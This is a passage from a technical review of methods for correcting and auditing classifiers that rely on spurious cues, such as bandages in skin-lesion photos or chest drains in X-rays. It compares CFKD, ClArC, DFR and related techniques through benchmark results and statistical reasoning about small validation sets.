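| Dataset version | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
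| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
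| Mean | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

CFKD did best overall, but much of the reliance remained. On three of the four symmetric versions, the corrected network still classified only about half of its worst group correctly (51.2% for Smiling, 52.1% for Blond and 45.9% for Camelyon17). On asymmetric Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge whether an altered tissue image was realistic.

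#### Why retraining the last layer barely helped

DFR raised the accuracy on symmetric Squares by one point. The network had already memorised the 32 images, so retraining on them changed it little. With the usual classification loss, an image's gradient on the last layer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. At p = 0.999 the gradient is a five-hundredth of its size at p = 0.5. The exception was Follicles, where DFR gained ten points. Its retraining set had 93 images per group, and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly beforehand.

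DFR's inventors recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender didn't do this because they wanted every method to use the same data, so their results probably understate what DFR can do with new images. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang tested their own method of retraining the last layer with both kinds of data. On Waterbirds, it hardly helped with training images but helped considerably with half of the validation set. That half contained many counterexamples, because the validation set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water.

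Their method needs no group labels. It looks for features shared by the images the network correctly assigns to a class and those it wrongly assigns to that class, then retrains the last layer so that these features no longer produce the prediction. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 83.4%, compared with 72.2% for a version of DFR that balanced only the classes. However, in an ablation on chest X-rays, the method helped somewhat even with random features, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from finding the shortcut.

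#### Who the teacher was

In place of a human expert, Delzer and Bender used a second network as CFKD's teacher, which they had trained on data without the spurious correlation. This made the experiment repeatable, but a developer with enough unbiased data to train such a teacher could use the teacher itself as her model. The scores therefore show how well CFKD can work if someone reliably judges every generated image. Delzer and Bender generated four versions of each of 1,000 images, and at five seconds per version, a person would need about five and a half hours to judge them all.

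*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* compares teachers on Squares. A human and a program that knew the location of the core feature both improved the network, though less than the unbiased network did. A teacher that decided at random reduced it to guessing. That result alone does not prove that the gain comes from the teacher's knowledge, because random decisions also put wrongly labelled images into the training set. A fairer control, which used the same image generator for ordinary augmentation without a teacher, reached 54.9% on symmetric Squares, compared with 94.5% for CFKD.

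CFKD also worked when the minority groups were empty, a case where DFR and Group DRO cannot run. Its success depended on the generator, and accuracy on Squares stayed at 51.1% with two of the three alternative generators. Sidney Bender, who devised CFKD, is an author of both papers, and the papers report the same CFKD scores on the five datasets they share, so the second is not an independent replication.

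### Fifty labelled images

Labels for the cue may be easier to obtain than counterexamples. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used them to find and switch off the part of a network that represents the cue:

1. Record the network's activations in the layer before the output for all training images.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on them. This small network rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from the list. Each number tends to stand for a single feature.
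3. For a few labelled images, compute how strongly each number correlates with the presence of the cue.
4. Set the 1% of numbers with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the activations, and pass them to the unchanged output layer.

One of their datasets contains photographs of skin lesions. Coloured bandages appear in half of the benign cases but in only 0.5% of the malignant ones, so a network can treat a bandage as a sign that the lesion is harmless. A ResNet-50 recognised only 33.5% of malignant lesions next to a bandage. With 50 labelled images, the method raised this to 74.3%. DFR needed 800 labelled images to reach 73.0%, and with 100 it made the network worse.

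All 50 images showed benign lesions, 25 with a bandage and 25 without, so the method had no counterexamples to learn from. Using a single class also keeps class differences from distorting the correlations.

The result depends on how neatly the network separates the cue. On Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older network, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 41.2% with 100 labelled images, while DFR reached 58.4%. The test set had 100 images per group, so each of these figures could be off by almost ten points. Ahsan and colleagues also had a balanced validation set of 200 images per group. They argue that the method can work without this set, because accuracy changed little as they switched off more of the numbers, up to about 70%.

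### Where the remaining reliance sits

DFR assumes that the fault is in the last layer. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) provides evidence for this from networks that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain often means that someone has already diagnosed it. In the training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without one.

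If the two classes are equally large, 75% of patients with a drain are ill, compared with 25% of those without. A network trained in the usual way builds these rates into its scores. Kina and Petersen correct for this after training by recalibrating the scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. The standard formula for moving a score r from a prevalence π to a common prevalence π* is

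r′ = (π*/π) r / [ (π*/π) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r) ].

If π* = 0.5, a healthy patient with a drain and a score of 0.6 gets a corrected score of 0.33, and an ill patient without a drain and a score of 0.4 gets 0.67, so the ill patient now ranks higher. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a more flexible curve to each group's validation images, weighting the images so that both classes counted equally.

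They tested a DenseNet, a standard image network, in two ways. In the aligned test, the ill patients had drains and the healthy ones did not, and in the misaligned test this was reversed. Before the correction, the AUC was 0.995 in the aligned test and 0.23 in the misaligned one, which is far worse than guessing. After the correction, it was 0.73 in both.

The correction uses only the network's score and the presence of a drain. If the network had learned only to detect drains, all patients with a drain would have had much the same score, and the corrected AUC would have been about 0.5. It was 0.73, so the output still contained information about the disease that the drain's effect had masked. Kina and Petersen conclude that the classification layers are the main bottleneck and that the features beneath them are largely sound.

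This method is more useful for detecting the shortcut than for removing it. The network still reacts to the drain, and someone has to record whether each new patient has one. The misaligned test set contained only 25 ill and 25 healthy patients, so the AUC of 0.73 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.87, and training the network ten times does not narrow it. The correction can also go too far. With MedImageInsight, a medical foundation model whose inner layers stayed fixed, the misaligned AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.89 while the aligned AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.73, as if a drain now counted against the diagnosis.

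The best place to insert the correction probably also depends on the cue. In Squares, where the cue is the brightness of the background, Delzer and Bender got the best results from P-ClArC when they inserted the correction directly after the first layer. Such a simple cue may already be mixed with the core feature by the last layer.

### Choosing between models

Most correction methods have settings, and each combination of settings produces a different model. Delzer and Bender chose the model with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a minority group has two validation images, one changed answer moves this average by 12.5 points. A model that gets 30% of the group right has a 9% chance of classifying both images correctly. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets both images right by luck.

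On asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy favoured inserting P-ClArC after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest after the sixth. On symmetric Squares, Delzer and Bender repeated the corrections with SpRAy group labels that were almost identical to the true ones, and RR-ClArC scored 86.8% instead of 79.6%. On asymmetric Squares, P-ClArC scored 76.2% instead of 85.2%. Differences of less than about ten points between methods in the table may therefore be due to chance. DFR and Group DRO have few settings to try, so there is less risk of selecting a model that scored well by chance.

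A few more examples make it considerably easier to identify the better model. Suppose one model gets 80% of counterexamples right and another 60%, with independent errors. With two counterexamples, the better model scores higher 46% of the time and ties 39% of the time. With ten, it scores higher 78% of the time.

Developers without counterexamples have tried other ways to choose a model. CFKD chooses the model whose generated images the teacher accepts most often, which again relies on the teacher. Zheng and colleagues used accuracy on the worst class. That can work if the shortcut harms one class more than the other, but it would fail in the watermark example, because the watermark-only model gets 98% of each class right on ordinary held-out data, while the core-feature model gets 90%.

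### Auditing with ten examples

Even five counterexamples can expose a strong shortcut. A model that uses only the watermark will get all five wrong, while one that uses the core feature with 90% accuracy will get at least four right 92% of the time. Explanations are worth adding only if they reveal something that the model's answers to these counterexamples do not.

In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a developer can predict which of several text models will do best in a new domain. The models perform about equally well on ordinary test data, and the developer has ten labelled examples from the new domain.

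One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Models often predict that it does if its words appear in the same order in the first. This shortcut fails for "The nurse believed the pilot was lying" and "The nurse believed the pilot". To measure reliance on a suspected shortcut, Singhal and colleagues computed attributions for each word, combined those of the words that the shortcut would use, and averaged the result over the ten examples. They ranked the model that seemed to rely most on the shortcut lowest.

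To obtain models that differed in their reliance, they trained copies of one network with varying amounts of data from the new domain. They then drew ten examples hundreds of times and counted how often each method put a pair of models in the right order:

| Test data | Accuracy on the ten examples | Best attribution measure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases with swapped words (PAWS) | 88.7% | 91.4% |
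| Entailment, shared word sequence (HANS) | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Entailment, complete clause (HANS) | 81.6% | 87.1% |

Counting correct answers was a strong baseline. The attributions helped most when two models were close in accuracy. In an artificial task with one model at 95% accuracy and another at 98%, counting correct answers on ten examples identified the better model 58% of the time, while using the attributions identified it every time.

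The best measures were all designed by someone who knew which shortcut the test data would break. Measures that did not target the shortcut ordered only 50% to 75% of the pairs correctly, so the method is of little help to an auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut. It was also unreliable when the models had different architectures. On PAWS, one measure ranked two pairs of models correctly almost every time and two other pairs wrongly every time. The attributions seem to reflect the type of network as much as its reliance on the shortcut. They are better suited to comparing a model with a retrained version of itself, which is the comparison a developer needs after trying to correct the model.

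#### Finding counterexamples in the training data

The more recent *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers using counterexamples from data the developer already has. For a feature that accompanies label k, it takes the training texts that contain the feature but have a different label, and measures how often the model still predicts k. It then compares this rate with the rate for texts that have neither the feature nor label k. Suppose that ten negative film reviews mention Spielberg and the model calls four of them positive, while it makes this mistake for 25 of 490 other negative reviews. The rates are 40% and about 5%, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Only features that show such a difference go on to an intervention test with edited texts, so the method does not generate edits for harmless ones.

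The screen uses real texts, so it avoids the artefacts of editing, but it can miss a shortcut if the model has memorised its training data. Most of Delzer and Bender's networks classified every training image correctly, including the counterexamples, so they would have passed the screen.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses this memorisation to detect counterexamples. A network classifies the images that follow the cue by one common rule but has to fit each counterexample individually, and these individual fits are fragile. When Kumar applies the same disturbance to every training image, the predictions for counterexamples flip far more often than the rest. On Waterbirds, giving the detected images more weight in training raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. An auditor could also look through the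 detected images for an unsuspected cue that most of them lack. She should expect some false leads, because a network presumably has to memorise mislabelled and unusual pictures too.

### Keeping some examples back

Examples used for training can no longer serve as an independent test, because the network may get them right by having memorised them, as it did with the 32 images for DFR. The test images that Hinns and Martens mixed into their action-recognition training set could no longer serve as a test for the same reason. Using examples to choose a model also compromises them, though less severely, because the best score among many models is partly due to luck.

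Five held-out counterexamples are enough to catch a model that relies entirely on the cue, but ruling out weaker reliance takes many more. If a model classifies all 20 held-out counterexamples correctly, its true error rate on such examples could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and with 50 the limit is 6%.

A developer with only 50 counterexamples could divide them into five sets of ten and train five models, each time leaving out one set and testing on it. This uses every example for both training and testing, but the result measures the training procedure rather than the model she deploys. She must also keep related images in the same set, because if one X-ray of a patient is in the training data and another is in the test data, the network may recognise the patient.
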